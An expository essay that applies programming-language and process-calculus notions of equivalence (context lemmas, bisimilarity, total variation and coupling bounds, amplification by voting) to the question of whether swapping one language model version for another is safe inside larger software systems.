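# Whether equivalence between language models survives embedding them in larger systems

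## Contextual equivalence, and what "equivalent" can mean for two language models

Suppose a company answers customer e-mails with software built around a language model, a program that takes in a text (the prompt) and produces another text (the completion). The software sends each e-mail to the model with an instruction to begin the reply with a single category word. If that word is "refund", the software fetches the customer's order and calls the model again, with the order and the model's first answer included in the prompt. The vendor then announces that it will retire this version of the model. The company's engineers run the old version and its successor on two thousand stored prompts, and graders who compare the answers find neither version better. The company then switches to the successor by changing one line of configuration.

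The engineers compared single answers, but they replaced a component, meaning a model inside a larger system of code, prompts, tools and perhaps other models. It is far from obvious that the comparison justifies the replacement. Programming-language theorists have worked on the same question for pieces of programs since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary needed here comes from them.

### Programs with a hole

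Insertion sort and merge sort are two ways to sort a list of integers. Insertion sort takes the numbers one by one and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts both halves and merges them in order. Functions that implement the two methods have little code in common, but a program that prints the median of a list prints the same number whichever function it calls. A program that looks for duplicates also gives the same result with either function.

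Morris (1968), in *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages*, extended the comparison from particular programs to any program by using what he called a context, which is an expression with a hole in it. Write E[ ] for the context and E[A] for the result of putting A into the hole. Two expressions are contextually equivalent if every context behaves the same whichever of them fills the hole. *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence* (Pitts) points out that this definition has no meaning until we specify how programs run and which of their results count as observable. For example, the two sorting functions are equivalent if only the printed output counts. But the running time of insertion sort grows with the square of the list's length, so a surrounding program with a one-second time limit can distinguish the two on a list of a million numbers, provided that an observer can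 see the timeout.

A single context is enough to refute an equivalence. In Pitts's example, a context that returns the second element of a list distinguishes [0, 1] from [0], because it yields 1 for the first list and nothing for the second. Proving an equivalence is much harder because the definition covers infinitely many contexts. Pitts remarks that even the most elementary law of his small language (applying a function to an argument amounts to substituting the argument into the function's body) does not follow immediately from the definition.

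He also shows that equivalence is the same whether an observer sees every final result or only whether the program returned 42. If some context gives the result *n* for one expression and not for the other, a slightly larger context can test for *n* and return 42 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. So even when a difference between two components looks unimportant, a surrounding program can turn it into a difference in whatever people look at.

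A congruence is an equivalence that still holds when both parts are placed in the same larger program. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026), which describes a library of machine-checked computer science, states this in terms of contexts, which are programs with a hole. If A and B are equivalent, then c[A] and c[B] must be equivalent for every context c. Many sensible equivalences are not congruences. For example, we might call two sorting functions equivalent if they give the same output on every list of at most ten numbers. But if each is placed in a program that appends a copy of the list to itself before sorting, the two programs can disagree on a list of six numbers, because the functions then receive twelve.

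Contextual equivalence cannot fail in this way, as Morris showed in a short proof. Let A and B be equivalent, and put both into some context E₁. If a further context E₂ separated E₁[A] from E₁[B], then the combined context E₂[E₁[ ]] would separate A from B, which contradicts their equivalence. Morris also showed, for the pure λ-calculus (a minimal language in which everything is a function), that his relation is the largest one meeting four conditions: it survives embedding, it does not equate everything, it respects ordinary steps of computation, and it never equates an expression that reaches a final form with one that does not. *The λ Insight Formally and the Science of Syntax*, a Harvard course note, counts the definition and this proof as the most lasting contribution of Morris's thesis.

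Contextual equivalence quantifies over all surrounding programs, so it is a congruence by definition and trivially survives embedding. But nobody can run two sorting functions, or two language models, in every possible surrounding program. People run an easier test instead, and the main difficulty is showing that passing it implies contextual equivalence.

### A cheaper test that suffices

For one well-studied language there is such a proof. PCF is a small typed functional language with numbers, functions and recursion. Robin Milner's context lemma of 1977, in the form that Longley (2016), in *The recursion hierarchy for PCF is strict*, gives it, states that two closed terms M and M′ of the same type are equivalent exactly when, for all closed arguments N₁, …, Nᵣ and every number *n*,

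M N₁ … Nᵣ evaluates to *n* if and only if M′ N₁ … Nᵣ evaluates to *n*.

In other words, it is enough to apply both functions to the same arguments and compare the resulting numbers. Other contexts, such as those that call the function inside a loop or pass it to another function, can't distinguish any pair of functions that this test doesn't. There are still infinitely many arguments to try, and some of them are themselves functions, but the test is far simpler in form. Longley adds that the equivalence stays the same if PCF is enriched with an oracle for every partial function on the natural numbers, although in general adding contexts can separate more pairs, and never fewer.

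*Full Abstraction for PCF* (2013) obtains the context lemma as a corollary of a much larger theorem and describes Milner's direct proof as quite subtle. The lemma also depends on the language. *Fully Abstract Normal Form Bisimulation for Call-by-Value PCF* (2023) restricts its contexts to plain applications, explicitly because the language is purely functional and so no function can remember anything from one call to the next. If the language adds a variable that functions can overwrite, the lemma fails, because a function that counts its own calls and starts returning wrong answers at the second one will pass every test that calls it once. The lemma can still hold in a language with randomness. *The Benefit of Being Non-Lazy in Probabilistic λ-calculus* (2020) proves a context lemma for a language whose expressions may choose at random, which is closer to the case of a language model.

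Comparing two models prompt by prompt is like Milner's test, in that both apply the component to an argument and look at the result. The guarantee that comes with Milner's test would be useful here too, but it may not carry over.

### A sensible equivalence that fails

The standard cautionary example comes from Milner's process calculus CCS, which describes a system by the actions it can perform. The process *a* performs the action a and stops. The process *τ.a* first takes a silent internal step τ, which is invisible from outside, and then performs a. The sign + denotes a choice, so *a* + *b* can perform either action, and performing one discards the other.

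Outside observers can't see a silent step, so it seems right to ignore it, as weak bisimilarity does. Two processes are weakly bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, adding or omitting silent steps as needed, and the resulting processes can go on matching each other in the same way. By this standard *a* and *τ.a* are equivalent. When *τ.a* takes its silent step, *a* matches it by staying where it is.

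The two processes are no longer equivalent when *b* is added as an alternative to each. The process *τ.a* + *b* can take the silent step, after which only *a* is available, though nobody outside has done anything. The process *a* + *b* can match that step only by remaining as it is, with *b* still available, so the match fails. Similarly, if a drinks machine runs an internal reset before it serves tea, no customer will notice as long as tea is all it sells. If the machine also has a coffee button, the reset sometimes cancels the coffee option before anyone has pressed anything.

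*Branching Bisimilarity for Processes with Time-outs* (2024) gives this pair for branching bisimilarity, which is stricter than weak bisimilarity. *A Complete Axiomatization of Branching Bisimilarity for a Simple Process Language* (2025) gives a simpler example. A process that does nothing is equivalent to one that silently turns into a process that does nothing, but they are no longer equivalent when each is combined with *b* by the choice operator. The paper notes that weak bisimilarity has the same problem. The equivalence ignores a difference that has no effect on a process on its own but matters when the process is one option in a choice.

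Milner's fix is stricter only about the first move. In rooted bisimilarity, a silent first step must be matched by at least one silent step. *τ.a* can begin with a silent step and *a* cannot, so the two no longer count as equivalent. *Unique Solutions of Contractions, CCS, and their HOL Formalisation* (2018) states the theorem that rooted bisimilarity is the coarsest congruence inside weak bisimilarity, which means that the fix separates no more pairs than it must. *A Formalization of Unique Solutions of Equations in Process Algebra* (2017) defines a congruence as "weakly bisimilar in every context" and then follows the same pattern as the context lemma, proving that the easier rooted test implies it.

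Strong bisimilarity, which treats silent steps like any others, needs no repair, and Henson and Montesi have a machine-checked proof that it is a congruence for CCS. Even within a single language, then, whether equivalence survives embedding depends on which reasonable comparison one chooses. Theorists still have to settle such cases one at a time. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, examine six equivalences for a calculus whose actions take random amounts of time. They find that several are not preserved under choice or when an action precedes the process, and they either tighten the equivalence or restrict the processes to which it applies. Similarly, one can compare language models more strictly or claim equivalence only for a limited range of surrounding systems.

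### Five grades of prompt-level equivalence

We can treat a language model as a map M that takes each prompt x to a probability distribution M(x) over completions. The prompt is all the text that the model reads in one call, including system instructions, earlier turns and tool results, and the sampling settings are part of M. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, similarly defines the rest of an agent as a set of states, a function that turns the current state into a prompt, and a harness function that computes the next state from the current state and the model's completion. (A harness is the code that runs a model as an agent.) The rest of the agent is thus a program with a hole that the model fills. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language whose programs call a model, and gives a machine-checked security theorem that covers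 every program in the language. The theorem is about information flow, but a guarantee about swapping models would likewise have to cover every program.

"Prompt-level equivalence" can refer to any claim that two models respond alike when compared one prompt at a time. People use it to mean at least five different things.

Two models are *exactly equal* if they have the same distribution over completions for every possible prompt. If a surrounding system only calls the model, with fresh randomness each time, a short proof shows that replacing the model with an exactly equal one doesn't change the distribution of the system's behavior.

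They are *ε-close* if, on every prompt, their distributions differ by at most ε in total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, summing over completions c.

Suppose the old version answers a certain prompt "yes" with probability 0.70 and "no" with 0.30, and the new one with 0.65 and 0.35. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" each differ by 0.05, and the probability of "yes or no" doesn't differ, so the total variation distance is 0.05. If the versions agree on all other prompts, they are 0.05-close but not exactly equal. Now suppose a fair coin picks the version, and a judge who knows both distributions sees one answer. The judge's best strategy is to guess "old" on a yes and "new" on a no, which is right 52.5% of the time. Brunet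 (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint on AI imitations of particular people, treats such a judge as the context and defines the judge's distinguishing advantage as |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is also 0.05 in this example. For the best judge of a single completion, the advantage always equals the total variation distance. Brunet cautions that the analogy is limited because contextual equivalence either holds or doesn't, whereas the behaviour of AI systems is random and comes in degrees.

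Models are *equal on tested prompts* if nobody has found a difference on a given finite set or distribution of prompts. Two versions may agree on all two thousand stored e-mails, all in English, while the new version returns an empty reply to anything in Portuguese. On Portuguese prompts the distance is 1, so the pair is not ε-close for any ε below 1. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026), which uses language models to help judge program code, acknowledges that its own method cannot prove equivalence on all inputs with finitely many queries. It therefore ties each verdict to stated inputs, observable behaviour and assumptions about the environment, and allows "unclear" as an answer. With language models, sampling can also miss differences on the prompts that are tested. Twenty samples from each version would very likely not reveal the gap between 0.70 and 0.65, even on the one prompt that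 has it.

*Equal in meaning* is a weaker claim. It requires only that a reader or grader judge the outputs to mean the same thing, even if the text differs. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, one model always replies "Canberra." and the other always replies "The capital is Canberra." No reader would object if one reply were swapped for the other. Yet the two distributions have no completion in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, and a string comparison of one reply from each is enough to tell the models apart.

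Finally, two models are *equal in score* if they have the same average result on a benchmark. For example, if one model misses only the third question on a ten-question test and the other misses only the seventh, both score 90%, but they give substantively different answers to those two questions.

These grades are only partly ordered by strength. Exact equality implies all the others, apart from chance differences due to sampling. But neither ε-closeness nor equality on tested prompts implies the other. The models in the Portuguese example are equal on the tests without being close, while a pair that is 0.05-close everywhere can still differ detectably on a tested prompt, given enough samples. Two models with the same distributions on the tested prompts are also equal in meaning and in score there. Equality in meaning implies equality in score only if the scoring ignores wording; on a benchmark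 that requires a one-word answer, one of the Canberra models passes and the other fails. If two models are ε-close, their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differ by at most ε.

The engineers in the opening example had shown, at best, that the two models' replies meant the same thing on two thousand prompts. Their software reads the first word of each reply, and replies with the same meaning can begin with different words.

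## Equal and nearly equal models under repeated calls

If the engineers' two versions had been exactly equal, changing the one line of configuration would have been safe for this software and any other that only sends prompts and reads replies. The proof goes through a run of the software one call at a time.

### Exactly equal models

As in O'Connor's definition of an agent, the surrounding system turns its state s (everything it has stored so far) into a prompt p(s). It then computes its next state h(s, c) from s and the model M's completion c, possibly using randomness of its own. We now replace M with an exactly equal model M′ and keep p and h the same.

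If M and M′ are exactly equal, every state has the same probability with either model after any number of calls. The proof is by induction. The state probabilities are the same before the first call because neither model has been called. Suppose they are the same after k calls, and take any state s. Both systems send the same prompt p(s) from s, so exact equality gives each completion c the same probability under M and M′. The pair (s, c) therefore has the same probability in both systems. The next state depends only on that pair and the system's own randomness, which the swap doesn't change, so the state probabilities are also the same after k + 1 calls.

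Whatever the system prints, pays out or deletes is determined by its states, so its results also have the same distribution. The number of calls need not be fixed in advance, since we can let a system that has finished stay in its last state. The same holds whether the state is a short transcript or the combined memory of ten agents that all run on M.

The proof assumes that the model affects the system only through the text of its completions, that every call draws a new sample, and that the system uses the sampling settings under which the two models are equal. Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary software.

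Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model, changes how long text takes to generate but provably leaves the distribution of the text unchanged. A small, fast draft model proposes the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the large model checks it. If the large model gives token v probability P(v) and the draft model gives it Q(v), the large model accepts a proposed v with probability min(1, P(v)/Q(v)). After a rejection, the software draws a replacement, choosing each token v with probability proportional to how far Q(v) falls below P(v). For instance, suppose P gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while Q gives each 0.5. The large model accepts every proposed "yes" and 60% of the proposed "no"s, and the software replaces the other 40% with "yes". So "yes" appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which matches P. In general, accepted proposals contribute the smaller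 of P(v) and Q(v) to the probability of v, and replacements contribute the rest of P(v).

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check several of the draft model's proposed tokens at once, and it saves most on text that the draft model predicts well. The large model has exactly the same output distribution with or without the draft model, but a surrounding system with a two-second time limit may receive an answer in one case and a timeout in the other.

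Many interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. Suppose the settings always select the most probable token, and one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6. Both reply "yes" every time, so their completions on this prompt are exactly equal. But a system that sends answers with a reported probability below 0.8 to a human will send only the second model's answer. If the system switches to random sampling, the completions will also differ, because one model will answer "yes" 90% of the time and the other 60%. A system that trains on a model's output or reads its weights can find further differences that the text doesn't show.

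A model can fail to draw fresh randomness for each call without this being detectable from single answers. Suppose two models each answer "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and the surrounding system asks a model twice and checks whether the answers match. If the draws are independent, the answers match half the time. If one vendor's server saves money by storing its first answer and returning it again, that model's answers always match. This resembles the function that counts its own calls, for which Milner's context lemma fails, because in both cases the calls depend on one another in a way that can't be detected from any single call.

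In practice, two copies of a model with identical weights often don't compute exactly the same results. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation in which one program generates text with a model and another uses the same model to compute training updates. The programs add the same numbers in different orders, which affects the result because computer arithmetic rounds at each step. (In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.) The programs may also store intermediate values at different precision.

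Most such differences are tiny, but some models can amplify them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the network selects. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has probability 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. Exact equality is therefore hard to achieve even with one set of weights, and it is hardly ever realistic for two versions of a model.

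### Nearly equal models

To see what ε-closeness implies for a system that makes many calls, it helps to draw the two models' answers together.

The old version answers "yes" with probability 0.70 and the new version with probability 0.65. We can draw both answers using one random number u, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The old version answers "yes" if u is below 0.70, and the new version does if u is below 0.65. Each version still answers with its own probabilities, and the two disagree only when u falls between 0.65 and 0.70. This happens with probability 0.05, which is their total variation distance. Probability theorists call such a joint draw a coupling. For any two distributions over completions, there is a coupling in which the two completions differ with probability equal to the total variation distance.

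Now run the old system and the new one side by side with coupled draws, and let them share any coins that the surrounding system tosses. They start in the same state and send the same prompt, so with probability at least 1 − ε they receive the same completion. If they do, they move to the same next state and again send the same prompt. All n completions therefore agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and whenever they all agree, the two systems do exactly the same thing. It follows that the probability of any event in the system's behaviour changes by at most

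1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

With ε = 0.001 and 200 calls, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.18. The simpler bound nε gives 0.2.

A surrounding system can reach the bound exactly. Suppose the new version behaves like the old one, except that on every prompt it returns an empty reply with probability 0.001, which the old version never does. An agent that aborts at the first empty reply never aborts with the old version, but with the new one it aborts in about 18% of runs of 200 calls. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing something about the surrounding system. For example, if the agent is known to retry once after an empty reply, it aborts only after two empty replies in a row, which has a probability of one in a million at each step, or about 0.02% over 200 steps.

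When the number of calls varies from run to run, the average number can replace n in nε, because the two systems can diverge only at calls that are made. A system that makes five calls in 99% of its runs and 200 in the rest averages 6.95 calls, so for ε = 0.001 its behaviour changes by at most 0.007.

We can also use the bound in reverse. If a company will tolerate a change of at most 0.05 in any probability, and a run takes up to 200 calls, the two models must be within about 0.00026 of each other on each call. Confirming a distance that small takes a very large number of samples.

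The derivation needs ε to hold on every prompt that the system can send, so a small average over test prompts isn't enough. Suppose two versions agree perfectly on 999 of 1,000 stored prompts and never agree on the last one, which contains a table. Their average distance is 0.001. If the surrounding system puts a table into the second prompt of every run, and the versions never agree on such prompts, then every run can come out differently. Li and colleagues prove a formal version of this point with an example in which two models differ by a fixed amount after one particular text and agree everywhere else. As that text becomes ever rarer, the average difference shrinks to zero while the largest difference stays the same, so no formula can bound the largest difference in terms of the average.

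An average distance between the models does suffice, however, if it is taken at each call over the prompts that the system sends when it runs on the old model. In the coupled run, the systems send the same prompts until the models' outputs first differ, so the total difference is at most the sum of these averages over the calls. A large difference on a prompt that comes up in one run in a million adds at most a millionth to the total. This covers the mixture-of-experts case above, where the worst-case ε is about 0.9 but the total difference is small if near-ties are rare. The guarantee holds only for this system, because another system sends different prompts and so has a different average.

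Differences build up in the same way within a single completion, because a model generates it one token at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Li and colleagues prove by induction that if two models' next-token distributions never differ by more than ε, their distributions over the first t tokens differ by at most tε. The induction works because each token adds at most the average difference between the next-token distributions. For example, if the next-token distributions are within 0.00001 of each other, the distributions over 100-token completions are within 0.001, and a system that makes 200 calls for such completions changes by at most 0.18, as before.

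For long texts this estimate soon becomes useless. As an illustration, Li and colleagues take texts of 4,096 tokens and a per-token distance of 0.005. The product is above 20, while no total variation distance can exceed 1. They get a better result from another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to what one of them produces. Divergences of successive tokens simply add up. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. If each token contributes a divergence of at most δ, the distance after t tokens is at most

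√(tδ/2).

In their example, δ is 0.0001 and the formula gives about 0.45 for the whole text. The same argument applies to calls instead of tokens, so the distance grows at most with the square root of the number of calls. Making a hundred times as many calls therefore raises the upper bound on the distance only tenfold.

The example of the empty replies is consistent with this, even though the difference there at first grew in proportion to the number of calls. In that example, the new version sometimes did something that the old version never did. A single such event identifies the new version, and the divergence, computed on what the new version produces, is infinite. The square-root formula is useful when both models can produce the same completions, with slightly different probabilities.

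### Amplification by copying and voting

The bound nε limits what a small number of calls can do. If the surrounding system may make as many calls as it likes, even a very small difference can become as large as a difference can be. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, prove this for programs that make random choices. They replace Morris's yes-or-no question about equivalence with a number, the context distance:

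δ(A, B) = the supremum over all contexts E of |Pr(E[A] terminates) − Pr(E[B] terminates)|.

The supremum is the maximum, or the value that the contexts approach without reaching. Two programs at distance 0 are contextually equivalent. At distance 1, some contexts distinguish them perfectly or arbitrarily close to perfectly.

The distance between two programs then depends on whether a context may copy the program in its hole. Let A always answer, and let B answer with probability 1/2 and otherwise run forever. If a context can use the program only once, the distance between A and B is 1/2. If it can copy the program, it can run n copies one after another and finish only when all of them have answered. It always finishes with A, but with B it finishes with probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the distance is 1. The distance is still 1 if B fails to answer only one time in a million,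 though the context needs many more copies.

Crubillé and Dal Lago say that the distance trivialises if any two programs that a context may copy are at distance 0 or 1. Their first theorem states that this happens in a version of their language in which every program terminates. Since termination can't distinguish programs there, they observe the probability that a program returns "true". If some context gives two programs different probabilities of returning "true", another context can push one probability as close to 0 and the other as close to 1 as we like.

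The second context works by counting. It runs n copies, counts the number k that return "true", and then tosses a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability f(k/n). The function f is continuous, takes values between 0 and 1, and satisfies f(α) = 0 and f(β) = 1. If each copy returns "true" with probability x, the whole context returns "true" with probability

P(x) = Σ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from 0 to n,

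where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. Each term is the probability of counting exactly k "true"s times the bias of the coin for that count. These sums are known as Bernstein polynomials. In his constructive proof that polynomials can approximate any continuous function, Bernstein showed that they come uniformly close to f as n grows. For large n, P(α) is therefore close to 0 and P(β) is close to 1. All that the context does is estimate x from the share of "true"s and look up in f which program it probably has.

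A majority vote is a cruder form of the same thing, with an f that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. Suppose two models answer "yes" to a question with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51. With three calls, the majority is "yes" with probability 3x² − 2x³, which is 0.485 for the first model and 0.515 for the second, so the difference grows from 0.02 to 0.03. With 1,001 calls, the majority is "yes" about 26% of the time for the first model and 74% for the second. With 10,001 calls, the figures are about 2% and 98%. The table compares the difference with the two limits derived above, for ε = 0.02 and a divergence of about 0.0008 per call.

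| Calls | Difference after a majority vote | Limit 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ | Limit √(nδ/2), at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 101 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 10,001 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Amplification is compatible with the nε bound because the vote always stays within the limits. For 1,001 calls, nε is about 20, so the bound no longer rules anything out. It does imply that no system could separate two 0.02-close models by 0.47 with fewer than 32 calls. If the models' divergence on every prompt is also no larger than that of the models used in the vote, the square-root limit raises the minimum to more than 550 calls. For models that say "yes" with probabilities 0.499 and 0.501, a separation of 0.95 takes about a million calls, a hundred times as many as for a difference ten times as large.

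A vote amplifies a difference only if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of its threshold. The versions that say "yes" with probabilities 0.70 and 0.65 differ by 0.05 on one call, but by only about 0.001 after a majority vote over 101 calls, because both votes almost always come out "yes". Voting therefore shrinks small differences between models on clear questions and amplifies them on close ones. Someone who uses voting to make a system more reliable will usually see the shrinking, and may wrongly conclude that voting always makes small differences harmless. Crubillé and Dal Lago build their amplifying context for a given α and β, so its threshold always lies between the two.

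This can matter even when the software takes no vote. Suppose the e-mail system handles 10,001 similar complaints a day and grants a refund whenever the model outputs "yes". The finance department suspends all refunds on any day when the system grants more than 5,000. It would suspend them on about 2% of days with one version and about 98% with the other, although hardly any customer could tell from a single reply which version produced it.

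### When copying does not help

The counting argument fails for programs that may run forever, because a context that waits for all n copies to finish may never get to count the results. Crubillé and Dal Lago give an example in which copying does not help a context tell two programs apart. One program never returns an answer, while the other returns one with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever. Their context distance is exactly 1/2, however many copies the context makes.

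The distance between a program that never answers and one that answers half the time can't be more than one half. A context that never runs its argument behaves the same with both programs. A context that does run it gets stuck at the first run with the program that never answers, and half the time it gets stuck there with the other program too, so the two cases can differ only in the remaining half. Crubillé and Dal Lago use more machinery to show that, for two programs that answer with probabilities a and b, the distance is the largest value of |aⁿ − bⁿ| over all n. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.99, the distance is about 0.71, which a context reaches by running 25 copies in a row, compared with 0.09 for a single run. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, it remains 0.1 because a second run brings the two probabilities closer together.

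The failure disappears if contexts can run copies in parallel and continue as soon as one answers. A context that starts many copies of the program that answers half the time will almost certainly get an answer, but it will wait forever for the program that never answers. Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that with this ability added, the distance trivialises again, even though programs may still run forever. For probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, their context forms groups of n copies, lets a group succeed if any copy answers, and requires every group to succeed. The number of groups grows exponentially with n and sets the threshold. The theorem establishes only that suitable contexts exist, and this construction is impractical, since separating 0.49 from 0.51 with groups of 100 takes 2¹⁰⁰ groups.

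Deployed language models are analogous to the terminating programs, because their operators cap the length of a completion and every call therefore ends after a limited number of tokens. The analogy is loose, since a language model isn't a term of the λ-calculus and a server can crash or hang. But the counting construction needs only a prompt that the system can send repeatedly, fresh randomness for each call, and something in the reply that a program can count. If two models are not exactly equal, they give some completion different probabilities on some prompt. A surrounding system can send that prompt many times, count how often exactly that completion comes back, and compare the count with a threshold halfway between the two expected counts.

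If we allow every surrounding system, with no limit on calls, ε-closeness gives no guarantee. Any two models that aren't exactly equal are then at distance 1, just like two models that never give the same answer to anything. Most software isn't built to tell two versions apart, and a system that amplifies their difference has to know which prompt and which completion to look for, but this doesn't provide a guarantee for surrounding systems in general. A claim that two models are ε-close is useful only with a limit on the number of calls or some knowledge of what the system does with the replies.

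### Operators that limit the difference

Process calculi let us obtain such knowledge piece by piece. Programmers build large systems from smaller ones with a few operators, such as running one part after another, running two parts at once, or repeating a part. If we know how much each operator can enlarge a difference, we can work out a limit on how much the whole system can enlarge it.

*Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* (Gebler, Larsen and Tini, 2016) does this for processes that make random choices, using a distance that is 0 for bisimilar processes and rises to 1 as their moves match less. The distance includes a discount factor λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 a difference counts fully whenever it appears, while a smaller λ reduces its weight with each further step.

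The choice operator never enlarges a difference. If two pairs of processes are at distances d₁ and d₂, the two choices built from them are at most as far apart as the larger of d₁ and d₂. In the earlier example of the drinks machine, choice broke weak bisimilarity, but this distance doesn't ignore silent steps and so avoids the problem. Running two processes in sequence or in parallel can enlarge the difference, though without discounting it is at most

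1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂),

which is the bound for two calls from the coupling argument. Gebler and colleagues explain the product in a similar way for sequences: a difference between the second parts can only show up if the first parts have agreed. If a company replaces the models in two stages of a pipeline, and the stages change by at most 0.01 and 0.02, the pipeline changes by at most 0.0298. An operator whose result differs by no more than the sum of the differences between its parts is called non-expansive. Choice, sequence and parallel composition all have this property.

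Repetition is not non-expansive, because the difference between two parts counts each time they run. Gebler and colleagues prove a weaker property, Lipschitz continuity, for iteration (running a process again and again) and replication (starting ever more copies of it). An operator is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that parts at distance d always give wholes at distance at most Kd. Halving the distance between the parts therefore halves the upper bound on the distance between the wholes. For a loop that calls a model at most n times, the coupling argument gives K = n.

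A loop with no limit on its length has no such constant as long as every step counts fully. The bound 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ tends to 1 as n grows, whatever the value of ε, and the agent that aborts at the first empty reply actually reaches it. Discounting changes this. Let a difference that first appears at call k count only λᵏ⁻¹ times its size. Adding up over all calls gives at most ε/(1 − λ), even if the loop never ends. With λ = 0.99 the constant is 100, and models that are 0.001-close give a discounted difference of at most 0.1. (This calculation limits how soon two runs part ways. Where a loop settles in the long run is another matter.)

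Some operators fail even this test. Gebler and colleagues discuss a copy operator that models how an operating system splits one running process into two. It has no Lipschitz constant, but it is uniformly continuous, which means that for any tolerance we choose for the whole, some nonzero tolerance for the parts guarantees it, whichever parts we use. That tolerance may have to be much smaller than the one for the whole.

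As a rough example of how this can happen, suppose an agent and all its copies split in two each round, and every copy calls the model once per round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies, so with ε = 0.001 the limit nε for that round alone has reached 1. With a discount of λ = 0.9 per round, a difference at that point has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the models are ten times closer, the limit reaches 1 after a little more than 13 rounds, when the weight is still about 0.25. Making the models ten times closer therefore reduces the limit for the system by less than a third, and without the discount it would not reduce that limit at all.

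Discounting later calls seems reasonable for a chat assistant whose user may leave at any moment, but not for an agent that spends 199 calls preparing a payment and makes it on the 200th. With λ = 0.99, a difference that first appears in the payment counts for less than 14% of its size, so the discounted distance can be small even if the new model often pays the wrong person.

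## Systems that send prompts the comparison never tried

The limits for nearly equal models hold only if the models are close on the prompts that the surrounding system sends. The engineers compared the models only on the e-mails, but their software also sends a second prompt containing the customer's order and the model's first answer. If the new version misreads orders that list two dates, testing it on more e-mails alone will not reveal the error.

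Many systems build their prompts this way, from retrieved documents, tool output and the earlier turns of a conversation. With two thousand e-mails, fifty order layouts and twenty category words, the second call alone can receive two million different prompts. Two models that match on the tested prompts may still differ on the others, so any guarantee of equivalence has to use some knowledge of which prompts the system will send.

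### Equivalence relative to an environment

Process theory has a notion of equivalence that holds only in a given environment. *Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions* (Grabmayer and Murgia, 2025) describes the version Kim Larsen introduced. The environment is itself a process, and a process placed in it can perform an action only if the environment currently offers that action. Both then move to their next states.

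Two processes p and q are equivalent relative to an environment e if two conditions hold for every action a that e offers. First, p can perform a exactly when q can. Second, if offering a takes the environment from e to e′, the processes that result from performing a are equivalent relative to e′.

Let p perform the action b and stop, and let q do nothing at all. The environment offers only the action a at first, and offers b once a has happened. Relative to this environment, p and q are equivalent, because p cannot perform a and so b is never offered. But if we put a in front of each, both a.p and a.q perform a, and the environment then offers b. Now p performs b and q can do nothing. The equivalence therefore fails inside one of the simplest possible surrounding programs, which takes a single step before running the part inside.

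To fix this, we follow the definition and compare p and q in the environment they will face after a. The processes a.p and a.q are equivalent relative to e if p and q are equivalent relative to every e′ that e can reach by offering a. For a larger program, we have to work out how the earlier steps have changed the environment at each point. In the example, we compare p and q in an environment that offers b, where they differ immediately.

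Larsen also proved a theorem about which environments make stricter tests. An environment f can simulate e if f can match every offer that e makes, at the start and at every later point. In that case, any two processes that are equivalent relative to f are also equivalent relative to e, so testing in f is enough. The converse holds under mild conditions, so if f can't simulate e, some pair of processes is equivalent relative to f but not relative to e. A test environment that leaves out something the real one offers will therefore miss a difference between some pair.

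It also matters what the tester can observe. Grabmayer and Murgia study a weaker comparison for testers who see only the records of finished interactions, not each step. If the environment is deterministic, this comparison finds the same differences as step-by-step testing, but otherwise it can miss some. Suppose a search tool returns either of two pages for the same query. The old version sometimes fails on the first page and never on the second, and the new version does the opposite. If the records omit the page whenever a run fails, both versions show successes with each page and some failures with no page recorded. To see the difference, we have to make the tool return the same page every time we compare the versions.

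For a language model, the environment is the rest of the system, and its offers are prompts. Larsen's theorem doesn't transfer directly, because it concerns which actions are possible, not how likely they are. The repair is also harder to carry out, partly because a model's replies can affect its later prompts. But the coupling argument for average distances led to the same advice, which is to compare components on the prompts they will receive in the system.

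### Evidence from longer prompts

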